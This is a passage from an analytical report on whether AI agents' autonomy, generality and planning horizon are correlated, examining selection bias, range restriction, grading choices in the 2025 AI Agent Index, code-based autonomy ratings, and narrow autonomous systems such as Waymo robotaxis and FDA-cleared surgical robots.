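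**A minimum on the total.** Let X be autonomy and Y generality, independent and each with a variance of 1. Their sum and their difference are then also independent, and each has a variance of 2. The rule keeps only the agents with a positive sum. Half a bell curve has 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the variance of the whole, so the variance of the sum falls to 0.727 while that of the difference stays at 2. Two identities give the rest:

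covariance of X and Y = (0.727 − 2)/4 = −0.318

variance of each = (0.727 + 2)/4 = 0.682

The correlation among the admitted agents is −0.318/0.682, or about −0.47. An agent with low generality can enter only if it has enough autonomy to make up for it, so the admitted agents show a trade-off that does not exist in the whole population. By the same method, a true correlation of about +0.47 would come out as zero.

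A real example comes from psychiatric research, where a depression score is the sum of individual symptom scores. A study of only depressed people therefore selects them on that total. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* finds that this proportion strongly affects the results of such analyses, and explains that selecting on the total often weakens the correlation between symptoms and can eventually make it negative.

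A rule that admits agents with above-average autonomy or generality discards only the quarter that are below average on both. The remaining agents average 0.266 on each property, with a variance of 0.929 and a covariance of −0.283, which gives a correlation of −0.30. The correlation is negative because an agent with below-average generality can enter only if its autonomy is above average. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits applicants for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The two abilities are negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated among applicants.

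Statisticians call these false trade-offs Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described the problem in 1946 using hospital patients.

The zero in the first row of the table holds under separate minimums for independent properties, whatever the shape of their distributions, but not always for properties that are merely uncorrelated. *Independence Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) proves that uncorrelated variables with a joint Student's t-distribution become positively correlated when each has a minimum at its mean. In that distribution, an extreme value of one variable tends to come with an extreme value of the other, in either direction. With five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values fairly common, the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.21. Agents' properties could follow this pattern if some developers made products that were unusual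 in every respect while most stayed close to the norm.

### Which rule does each Index use?

An agent had to meet all four of the 2025 agency criteria, so each criterion set a separate minimum. If annotators applied them as written, the criteria could have weakened a correlation between autonomy and generality but would not normally have created a negative one. Borderline cases may be an exception. Staufer and colleagues describe agents as having "a combination" of the four properties "to some significant degree", and an annotator might have let high autonomy make up for doubtful generality. The criteria would then have worked partly like a minimum on the four properties' total, which could create a negative correlation.

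The 2024 comparison with ChatGPT-4o is closer to requiring a minimum total across four characteristics. Two of them, direct impact and long-term planning, resemble autonomy and planning horizon, so the false trade-off would appear mainly between those two. Generality is not among the four and had its own minimum. If a researcher graded the 67 systems in the 2024 Index and found no link between autonomy and planning horizon, that would not show that the two are unrelated among agents in general.

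An agent could meet the 2025 Index's impact criteria through either its own popularity or its developer's size and standing. Leaving out agents with neither should produce a false trade-off between popularity and company value. This would affect the correlation between autonomy and generality only indirectly, for instance if broader agents were more popular and larger companies allowed their agents less autonomy.

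Such an indirect effect is likely to be small. Suppose generality has a correlation of 0.5 with popularity, autonomy has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with company value, and the four are otherwise unrelated. If a catalogue admits only agents that are above average in popularity or company value, then popularity and company value have a correlation of −0.30 among the admitted agents, but the correlation between autonomy and generality changes by only 0.07.

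### How much does a narrow range of generality matter?

The general-purpose rule probably affects the correlation more than any other 2025 criterion, because it removes so much of the variation in generality. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores can compare scores with job performance only among the people hired. Their scores are similar, so the test looks like a poor predictor even if it would have separated good applicants from bad ones.

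Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the formula that the psychologist Thorndike proposed for recovering the full correlation from the restricted one. Rearranged, it predicts the restricted correlation:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all agents, r' is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of generality among admitted agents divided by its standard deviation among all agents. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, the top of the fraction is 0.18 and the bottom is √0.6724 = 0.82, so r' is about 0.22, and a fairly strong correlation among all agents would look weak among those admitted.

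Whether u could be as low as 0.3 depends on how generality is distributed. It probably doesn't follow a bell curve, because companies sell many narrow agents. If it did, a catalogue that admitted only agents of at least average generality would have u = 0.60 and r' = 0.41, and a catalogue would have to exclude more than 99% of agents to bring u down to 0.3. But if, out of 100 deployed agents, 45 had generality grade 1, 20 had grade 2, 32 had grade 3 and 3 had grade 4, the standard deviation would be 0.94. A rule that required at least grade 3 would admit 35 agents, nearly all with the same grade, and their standard deviation would be 0.28. Then u would be 0.28 / 0.94, or 0.30, even though the catalogue admitted more than a third of all agents.

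The formula makes three assumptions:

- Autonomy rises or falls with generality along a straight line.
- Autonomy varies equally widely around that line at every level of generality.
- The catalogue selects on generality alone.

The 2025 Index violates the last assumption because it also has a minimum for autonomy. The other two are doubtful. If autonomy fell with generality among narrow agents but rose with it among broad ones, a catalogue of broad agents would show only the rise, and no formula could recover the fall. Pfaffel and colleagues report that in psychological testing the corrected figure is usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, even when the assumptions fail. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those studies concern test scores, which fit the assumptions much better than six-point grades for software do.

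A minimum on generality also affects the correlation between the other two properties. Suppose that autonomy, generality and horizon all correlate with one another at 0.6, and that a catalogue restricts generality to u = 0.3. In the catalogue, autonomy and horizon would each correlate with generality at 0.22, but with each other at 0.41. The entry rule would have produced this whole difference, but a researcher might take it as support for the prediction, drawn earlier from Gwern's argument, that autonomy goes together more reliably with horizon than with generality.

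Restricting one property can even strengthen the correlation between two others. *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* gives a worked example in which the first of three variables is confined to a narrow range. Its correlation with the second variable falls from 0.81 to 0.48, as Thorndike's formula predicts. But the correlation between the second and third variables, neither of which is restricted directly, strengthens from −0.33 to −0.49. This happens because the restriction removes some of the variation in the second variable that was unrelated to the third.

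### Filters outside the formal criteria

An agent could also be left out of the 2025 Index because no chatbot mentioned it. In several of their published prompts, Staufer and colleagues asked for significant AI agents that are "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". "Agentic" can refer to autonomy, planning or range of tasks, so a product might have reached the candidate list by being outstanding in any one of them. This would work somewhat like a minimum on the total of the three. In a stricter follow-up prompt to Claude, they defined "actually agentic" as having every capability in a set.

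Two other prompts include conditions on scope. One is for coding agents that can also take non-coding actions, which favours broader agents before any screening. The other allows specialised agents but says they should be "more significant", with even more users. As a result, narrow agents on the candidate list would tend to be more popular than broad ones, even if that isn't true of the market as a whole. The chatbots presumably also relied on what companies and journalists had written, so a product advertised as autonomous was more likely to appear than a similar product described as an assistant.

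Selecting agents by search volume also introduces bias. Staufer and colleagues used estimates of Google searches for each agent's top five keywords. They acknowledge that people may not search by name for an agent built into a larger product, and that enterprise agents attract fewer searches than consumer products. A large company's enterprise agent could still enter the Index through the company's value, but a start-up's could not. If start-ups give their enterprise agents more or less autonomy than large companies do, the Index would misrepresent enterprise agents as a group.

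The public-availability rule excludes limited early releases and agents that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues note that systems inside the leading AI companies are especially opaque, and suggest that future work cover them along with domain-specific agents. A company can give its own agents access and freedom that it would not give to customers' agents, and it may use stronger models than it sells. If these internal agents are high on all three of autonomy, generality and planning horizon, excluding them removes some of the best evidence for a positive correlation. Nobody has measured whether this matters more than the exclusion of narrow autonomous agents, which removes evidence against one.

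Staufer and colleagues say that their findings may not generalise fully because their criteria favour the most significant agents, and smaller or newer agents may show different patterns. They are discussing transparency and risk, but the caveat applies equally to the relation between autonomy and generality.

### How precise is a correlation from 30 agents?

Even with perfect entry rules, 30 agents would give only a rough estimate. Suppose a researcher graded them and found a Pearson correlation of 0.30. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal:

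z = ½ ln((1 + 0.30)/(1 − 0.30)) = 0.310

The standard error of z is 1/√(30 − 3) = 0.192. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from −0.068 to 0.687, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.07 to 0.60. The data from 30 agents would therefore be compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one. It would take about 44 agents for the interval around an observed correlation of 0.30 to exclude zero, and about 80 for a correlation of 0.22, the value in the range-restriction example.

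The interval is calculated as if the 30 agents were independent draws from a larger population. But OpenAI makes five of them, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each, and almost all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Products from one company may share its approach to user approval, so the 30 agents probably provide less information than 30 unrelated ones would. One could also treat the Index as a nearly complete list of the agents that met its criteria. The correlation among those agents would then have little sampling error, but it would describe only them.

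Thorndike's formula can't give a reliable estimate here, because it magnifies the uncertainty along with the correlation. With u = 0.3, it would correct the observed 0.30 to 0.72, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.93. With u = 0.6, the corrected figure would be only 0.46. Choosing between these values of u requires deciding which agents count as "all agents" and then finding out how widely generality varies among them. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises the same difficulty for employment tests, where the right comparison group is everyone who applied for the job. Researchers can at least hope to find those applicants' scores. For AI agents, the comparison group could be the 95 candidates, the more than 600 products on the directory AIAgentsList.com or every automated assistant that any company runs, and each would give a different u.

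## How do coding choices create or hide a correlation?

Even with a complete list of deployed agents, someone would have to grade each one on autonomy, generality and planning horizon before checking whether the three go together. Social scientists call this step coding. The wording of the scales, the choice of a single number for an agent that spans several levels, and the documents annotators read can each create a correlation between unrelated properties or hide a real one.

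### Scales that measure the same thing twice

The 2025 AI Agent Index has no separate grade for planning horizon, because one field covers both horizon and autonomy. The notes in that field mostly explain the autonomy level, so a horizon grade based on them would partly repeat the autonomy grade. The Claude Code entry mentions planning only to describe what the agent does without approval, and the Agentforce entry does not comment on planning.

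The autonomy scale itself overlaps with planning horizon. Feng and colleagues name its levels after the user's role, but they also describe L3 agents as planning and acting over extended time horizons and L5 agents as doing so over long ones. A user can be only an observer even when a task takes ten seconds, so the L5 role doesn't require a long horizon. Staufer and colleagues kept the time-horizon wording at L3 in their guide for annotators but dropped it at L5, so annotators can count a long run as evidence for L3 over L2 but not for L5 over L4.

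Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale overlaps with generality instead, because its lower grades depend on how many tasks an agent automates. If the scale is read literally, an agent that can do only one thing cannot get past A.1, however little supervision it has, and the same agent is graded G.1 for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't read their scale this way, since they give AlphaGo A.3 for autonomy although it plays only Go, but another annotator might read it literally.

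Their autonomy and goal-complexity grades for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, overlap in a different way, because the model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions raises both. They give it A.3 for autonomy because it can carry out extended sequences without direct supervision, and GC.4 for goal complexity partly because its sequences can be longer than ChatGPT-3.5's. They also reserve the top goal-complexity grade for agents that can interpret underspecified objectives, while Staufer and colleagues treat handling underspecified instructions as part of generality. Anyone who took goal complexity from the first framework and generality from the second would count this ability twice.

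Some scales define autonomy by planning horizon. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares autonomy levels from several fields, including a set based on METR's test tasks. That set runs from tasks of a few minutes to day-long tasks at level 4 and tasks of a week or a month at level 5. A researcher who used it to measure autonomy, and human working time to measure horizon, would find a correlation close to 1 in any collection of agents.

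Partial overlap has a smaller effect, but not a negligible one. Suppose that the user's role R and the planning horizon H are unrelated, and that each has a variance of 1. An annotator's autonomy grade is, without anyone intending it, three parts role and one part horizon, or 0.75R + 0.25H. Its correlation with horizon is

0.25 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.32

If a researcher calculates an autonomy grade as 0.75 × role + 0.25 × planning horizon, with both scores standardized to a variance of 1, the grade will correlate with horizon at 0.32 even when role and horizon are unrelated, because horizon is part of the grade. With equal weights, the correlation would be 0.71. This overlap can also hide a trade-off. If role and horizon had a correlation of −1/3, the covariance between the grade and horizon would be 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 = 0, and the researcher would report no relation.

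An annotator can avoid most of this by asking what role the user plays while keeping the job the same, as Feng and colleagues do in their hypothetical example. The annotator can then code the planning horizon from separate evidence, such as recorded running time.

### One product, several levels

A rank correlation needs one autonomy number per product, but many entries in the 2025 Index give a range. Here are four such entries, with three ways of reducing each range to a single number.

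| Product | Published levels | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity Comet | L4–L5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1–L3 in design, L5 deployed | 1 | 5 | 3 |

By lowest level, Breeze is joint last with Claude Code. By highest level, it is joint first with Comet.

A researcher could report a strong correlation or none from the same four entries, depending on whether they use each product's lowest level, midpoint or highest level. Suppose a grader ranks the products by generality, from broadest to narrowest, as Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Breeze. That order is debatable, but it is the same in all three cases. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total of six pairs. With the lowest levels, five pairs agree and one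 ties, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. With the midpoints, four agree, one disagrees and one ties, which gives 0.50. With the highest levels, two agree, two disagree and two tie, which gives 0.

For Breeze, only the deployment grade is relevant, so we can drop the design levels. That leaves Breeze with the single grade L5, and the coefficient is 0 whether we use the lowest or the highest levels of the other three. We can't settle Claude Code's grade like this, because its users do run it both ways.

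Turning a range into a yes or no, as the AI Agent Index website does when it counts agents with frontier autonomy, loses even more information. If the cut-off were L4, only Comet would pass by its lowest level, but all four products in the table would pass by their highest, leaving no variation in autonomy to correlate with anything.

Neither edition of the AI Agent Index gives each configuration its own row. According to the index's page on the 2024 edition, different releases and configurations of an agent share one entry. Separate rows for Claude Code in plan mode and Claude Code with automatic approval, for example, would be cleaner, but several rows from one product are not independent evidence, and a product with many modes would count for more than a product with one.

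### Grading the most capable version

When a platform let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues told annotators to grade the most capable agent a customer could readily set up and to note the default settings. Where a company sold both ready-made agents and a builder for similar uses, they merged the two into one listing and again documented the most capable result. This makes sense for a study of risk, since somebody will presumably use the most powerful setting.

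Breeze's L5 grade applies only to agents that run on automatic triggers. Customers decide, while building an agent, whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. A catalogue that graded default settings would probably put Breeze at L4 or below, because the user would still have to approve the agent's actions.

Recording a product's highest autonomy level also favours products with many modes. Suppose each mode is equally likely to be at any of the five levels, independently of what the product can do. Products with one mode would have an average level of 3. Products with four modes would have an average highest level of 4.4 and an average lowest level of 1.6. Products with more modes would therefore look more autonomous if coders recorded the highest level, and less autonomous if they recorded the lowest.

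If adjustable products also tend to be more general, the first researcher will find a positive correlation between autonomy and generality, and the second will find a negative one. Adjustable products plausibly do tend to be more general. Cihon and colleagues describe the flexible platforms they examined as letting users build agents with several degrees of autonomy, and the specific applications as more constrained on most counts.

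### What the developers' own documents can show

The 2025 Index draws on public material, including help pages, websites, demonstration videos and published papers. The annotators also opened accounts and tried the interfaces where they could. Seven of the 30 agents have an open-source framework, but even for open-source agents the annotators read the documentation, not the code. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% replied in any form, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

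The best documents for grading an agent are agent-specific "system cards", which University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes as formal documents covering everything from autonomy levels to real-world risks. It reports that developers had published them for just four agents. The grades for the other 26 rest on material that companies wrote mainly to sell the product or explain how to use it.

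Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate. In one press release, HubSpot (2025) described its Breeze Agents both as specialised colleagues that handle entire workflows and as virtual teammates that work side by side with people. On the Feng scale, the first description sounds like L4 or L5 and the second sounds like L2.

One of these products, HubSpot's customer agent, passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks, according to *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on the commercial review site G2. That falls short of handling entire workflows, but it is only indirect evidence of overstated autonomy. An agent that fails a task without consulting anyone would still be highly autonomous if autonomy is judged by the user's role. G2 also scores a missing task as zero, so the average may partly reflect tasks with no result.

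Fortune's *Agentic AI moves beyond hype* (2025) covers a session on agents in large companies, with speakers from Zillow, Experian and Okta. Its headline described true autonomy as some way off, and the speakers agreed that it was still early days. The session's sponsor, Salesforce, advertises Agentforce as a "proactive, autonomous AI application". This is weak evidence too, because it comes from a single event. None of it shows how common exaggeration is across the 30 agents.

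The annotators looked beyond the marketing adjectives. For example, they rated deployed Agentforce agents below L5 because of the approval step. Checking for such a step is a good way to avoid being misled by marketing, as long as the documents describe the step accurately.

Exaggeration would matter less if every company did it equally. Adding one level to every product doesn't change their order, except where it creates ties at L5. Exaggeration creates a false correlation when some companies exaggerate everything and others are modest. Suppose that autonomy and generality are unrelated, with a variance of 1 each, and that each company adds the same amount of exaggeration to both. If that amount has a variance of v across companies, the correlation between the recorded grades is v/(1 + v). If the standard deviation of the exaggeration is half that of the real properties, v = 0.25 and the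 correlation is 0.20. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.50.

### When a blank becomes a grade

The Index's 227 blank fields are another source of error. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" when they confirmed that the feature doesn't exist. This distinction matters for autonomy because the guide defines L5 as having no means for user involvement, which is hard to confirm from documents. If a company never mentions a way to intervene, the annotator has to decide whether none exists or the company just didn't document one.

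Four agents, including Breeze, run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. For many enterprise agents, the annotators could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Treating undocumented features as absent would push such products towards L5. Poor documentation probably lowers generality ratings, since an annotator is unlikely to credit an agent with abilities that nobody has described. A badly documented product could then look both more autonomous and narrower than it is, and enough such products would create a negative correlation between autonomy and generality.

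There is slight evidence that how annotators treated missing information could matter in practice. Information is missing from 66% of the safety, evaluation and impact fields for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Chat agents have the least missing information and also the lowest typical autonomy. But these fields don't cover autonomy, and the large AI companies that make many of the chat agents publish more about safety in general, so the pattern may have nothing to do with how annotators treated the gaps.

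Dropping every agent with an incomplete entry would leave only Claude Code, the one agent with information in all eight safety fields. Dropping only the agents with unclear autonomy would keep more of them, but would favour companies that document their controls, which may well be the companies that build in more controls.

### What 37 discrepancies reveal

Seven of the nine authors annotated the agents, each covering a group of fields for all 30 agents. This is a sensible design for ranking, because if one expert is slightly generous in assigning L4, that generosity applies to every agent and the ranking changes little. If each expert had graded four or five products instead, differences between the experts would have looked like differences between agents.

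At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The two disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, and settled these by discussion.

This low figure suggests that the Index contains few plain factual errors, but it doesn't show how reliable the autonomy levels are. The 1,350 fields include the agent's name, its website and the developer's place of incorporation, which any two careful people would agree on. Only 30 of the fields are for autonomy, and Staufer and colleagues don't break down the 37 discrepancies, so anywhere from none to all 30 of the autonomy fields could be among them.

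Reviewing a grade is also easier than producing one, so a reviewer who sees "L3–L4" with a reasonable explanation may accept it, even if they might have written "L4–L5" from scratch. The automated check had the same weakness, because the published prompts gave GPT-5.2 the current annotation before asking what inaccuracies it had found through web search. A person then compared the two versions. This procedure is good at catching an outdated price, but it doesn't produce an independent second grade.

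The usual test is to have two or more people grade the same products separately and calculate a kappa coefficient, which allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of products and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. When nearly all products have the same grade, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even with 95% agreement.

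Unreliable grades generally hide a correlation if their errors are random. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(a × g), where a and g are the shares of variation in the autonomy and generality grades that reflect real differences. With a = 0.7 and g = 0.5, a true correlation of 0.60 shrinks to 0.35. Errors that both grades share, such as those caused by overlapping wording or exaggerated claims in a press release, raise the observed correlation. An observed correlation of 0.35 could therefore come from a strong relation weakened by random error, or entirely from shared bias.

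### Grading the code

Cihon and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the developer's description by reading the program's code. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and graded each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. They looked for specific settings such as "human_input_mode", which determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Other settings control whether the agent can execute code, whether it runs inside a sealed container and how many rounds of interaction it may have.

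Three researchers graded ten applications. Their overall kappa was 0.64, which counts as substantial agreement by the usual convention, but it varied a great deal between attributes:

| Attribute | What "higher" means | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | No limit on the interactions between agents | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | The agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Access to both the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
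| Observability | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Code execution that permits arbitrary actions | 0.30 |

The low figure for actions is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an agent's generality from its code. Developers can add their own tools or bring in a second framework, so the main settings don't show everything an application can do.

The method also makes autonomy overlap with the other two properties. Cihon and colleagues define autonomy through both oversight and impact, so the power to execute arbitrary code raises an application's autonomy. A score that added up all five attributes would include much of generality and some of planning horizon. The human-in-the-loop attribute alone is much closer to autonomy in Feng's sense.

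Comparing the attributes separately gives a small test of the report's question. Orchestration is a rough proxy for planning horizon, since a cap on rounds limits how long an application can keep going. Of the 45 pairs among the ten applications, nine have the same order on human involvement and orchestration, seven have opposite orders, and 29 tie on at least one of the two. Kendall's coefficient, counting ties as before, is 2/45, or 0.04. For human involvement and actions, seven pairs have the same order, two have opposite orders, and 36 tie, so the coefficient is 0.11. Applications that never consult the user were therefore barely more likely to run without a limit or to take arbitrary actions.

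Ten applications graded on a three-point scale can't support much of a conclusion, especially when seven of them have the top grade for human involvement. Cihon and colleagues also chose the applications for popularity or significance, and most were tools for developers. The result is still interesting because the grades for orchestration and human involvement both come from explicit settings rather than marketing. AutoGen had over 2,300 dependent projects at the time, and Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to grade all of its open-source applications, which would solve the problem of the small sample.

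Even with more applications, the results of code inspection would be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. A setting that requires approval doesn't distinguish them. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. Feng and colleagues object more broadly that code doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. The method also requires access to the code, so it can't be used on the 23 fully closed agents in the 2025 Index.

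### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose observing the agent in an "assisted evaluation", where it attempts a set of tasks with a user available. The user may be a person or another AI agent. The evaluator first sets a success rate T.

1. In the opening round, the user gives no help. An agent that reaches T on all the main tasks gets L5.
2. If it falls short, the user begins to approve or reject actions, as an L4 user would.
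3. If it still falls short, the user adds feedback and preferences, as at L3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluator reads the record of the user's involvement and assigns the matching level.

An L1 grade takes five rounds, so the evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down. Feng and colleagues offer this as a sketch and don't report testing it.

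It would replace guesses from documents with observed behaviour, but it would also build in a correlation with planning horizon. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 67%. If T is 80%, only the first gets L5, even if their developers made identical decisions about involving the user. On 15-minute tasks, or with T at 60%, both get L5.

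The choice of tasks can also make an agent's autonomy grade depend on its generality. An agent built for legal analysis would fail a broad test that included booking travel, and get a low autonomy grade for being narrow. Testing each agent only within its own field avoids this, but then an L4 grade in law and an L4 grade in travel come from different tests, and nobody knows whether those tests are equally hard.

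The procedure also has no obvious grade for an agent that performs badly and gives its user no way to intervene. If it fails the opening round, it is L5 by design but hasn't performed well enough to justify that grade, and the user can't become more involved. Conversely, an agent that must wait for approval would stall in the opening round however capable it was, although the record would at least show that it needed only a few clicks.

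Code inspection can show what the developers permit, and assisted evaluation can measure how much help the agent needs to succeed, so using both on the same agents would be informative. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing code inspection with tests of running agents for selected systems. The seven agents with open frameworks in the 2025 Index, which include Browser Use, OpenAI's Codex and n8n, would be good ones to start with.

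## What appears when narrow but highly autonomous systems are counted?

Robotaxis, some surgical robots and the guns that defend ships against missiles act with little human direction, but each does only one kind of work. The 2025 AI Agent Index lists none of them, and better grading of the systems it does list wouldn't make up for the omission. Other researchers have graded or counted these machines, and their results are direct evidence on whether a system can be highly autonomous without being general.

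### Four profiles on the same scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate two language models and two narrow systems on the same scales. The language models are ChatGPT-3.5, used as a plain chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools such as browser control.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | G.2 | A.4 | GC.4 | E.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | A.3 | GC.4 | E.3 |
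| AlphaGo | G.1 | A.3 | GC.2 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | A.2 | GC.3 | E.2 |

AlphaGo chooses every move alone, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults, so its autonomy grade is A.3. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 because its user has to start each task and check the output. The Waymo car drives through traffic without human control but may ask for help in unusual situations. Its goal complexity matches Claude's because a ride means planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Its generality grade, G.2, covers the set of tasks that driving requires.

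Comparing the systems in pairs, as Kendall's coefficient does, shows which properties separate.

| Properties compared | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Ties | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and generality | 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Autonomy and goal complexity | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Goal complexity and generality | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.33 |

Autonomy and generality go together least. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four systems but less generality than either language model, while ChatGPT-3.5 has the least autonomy and shares the top grade for generality. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are the only pair in which the more autonomous system, AlphaGo, pursues the simpler goal.

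These coefficients can't serve as estimates for AI systems in general, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the four systems to illustrate their method, which favours systems with different profiles. The result is also fragile, since the coefficient for autonomy and generality would change from −0.33 to +0.17 if a grader read the autonomy scale literally and gave AlphaGo A.1 for automating a single task. All three disagreeing pairs include a narrow system. When only the two language models are compared, Claude has more autonomy and goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5 and the same generality, so no trade-off appears.

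The profiles can establish that a particular combination exists, which takes only one well-documented system. AlphaGo is a weak example because it acts only inside a game, and Waymo is a much better one.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In September 2026, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that expanding public rides to Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the service to 14 cities.

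The cars drive only inside areas the company has opened. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates by region, from about 130 km² in Dallas and Houston to more than 900 km² in Phoenix. Twelve regions add up to roughly 3,900 km². In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) in five places within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

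None of this growth changes the car's generality grade, because a car that can drive in more suburbs still only drives. But it could change the autonomy grade, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve A.4 for systems that do all their tasks alone "in certain circumstances", and the service areas are part of those circumstances. A Waymo that could drive anywhere would be closer to A.5 even if people supervised it as much as they do now.

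Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they would have less than two minutes for the average ride.

Waymo maintains that these staff advise the car and never drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, which the company mentioned in a letter to Senator Ed Markey. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though they had not done so outside training. All seven operators in Markey's inquiry claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a federal investigation into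 an incident with a Waymo car "casts doubt on this claim". If a car does follow bad advice, the remote staff have more control than the word "advice" suggests, though only when the car asks for help.

Waymo's grade on Feng and colleagues' scale depends on who counts as the user. The passenger names a destination and then has almost no part in the driving, which is close to L5. If the company's staff count too, the car is closer to L4, since it contacts a person when something blocks it. Either way, Waymo's cars are highly autonomous within a single domain and operate on public roads at a large scale.

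Waymo's planning horizon is modest. In February the fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about ten miles per ride, including any driving between passengers. A human driver would usually need less than an hour for such a trip. So Waymo is high on autonomy but fairly low on generality and horizon, despite its high grade for goal complexity.

### Narrow products built on general models

The software agents that the 2025 Index considered but left out are less clear-cut cases of high autonomy in one field. Devin, for example, is a programming agent at L4 on the Feng scale, but an agent that writes and runs code can also use that code to do other work, which is why Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code. Devin may therefore be narrow mostly in what its customers buy it for.

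The legal agent Harvey and the customer-service agent Sierra are similarly hard to classify. One grader might call them narrow, and another might call them general models with restrictions. Their autonomy would also need a separate grade for each configuration, since people have a very different role when a legal agent drafts a contract for a lawyer's approval than when a customer-service agent issues refunds on its own.

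Physical machines avoid the problem of hidden generality. No change of settings will make a bone-milling robot book a flight.

### Surgical robots

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded the autonomy of every surgical robot they could find that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and grouped the relevant reports into 49 distinct robots, merging older models with their successors. They assigned each robot the highest level it can reach.

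| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon directly controls every movement | 42 |
| 2 | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a task that the surgeon selects | 4 |
| 3 | The robot proposes a plan for the patient, the surgeon approves or revises it, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
| 4 | The robot selects the best plan and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | 0 |
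| 5 | The robot plans and operates without approval | 0 |

Highly autonomous surgical robots are very rare in these counts, but the robots vary enough in both autonomy and scope to compare the two. About 73% of the 49 robots serve several specialties, while each of the three Level 3 robots does one kind of procedure: milling bone for knee and hip implants, taking prostate biopsies, or extracting hair follicles for transplants.

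The Level 2 robots are mostly narrow too. Based on the specialties Lee and colleagues list, only one of the seven robots above Level 1 clearly serves more than one specialty (Senhance, for general surgery and gynaecology). A second, CorPath GRX, qualifies if interventional radiology and cardiology count separately. If autonomy and breadth were unrelated, about five of the seven should be broad. A random draw of seven from the 49 would contain two or fewer broad robots only about 1% of the time. This suggests a real negative relation between autonomy and breadth, although the calculation assumes that the 73% figure counts specialties in the same way.

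However, the breadth of a Level 1 robot comes largely from the surgeon. The da Vinci system, the best-known example, does nothing automatically. It is useful in many operations because the surgeon controlling it knows how to perform them. If generality means the range of tasks a robot can do by itself, da Vinci has none, and the bone-milling robot is more general. Under that definition, the negative relation between autonomy and generality becomes positive.

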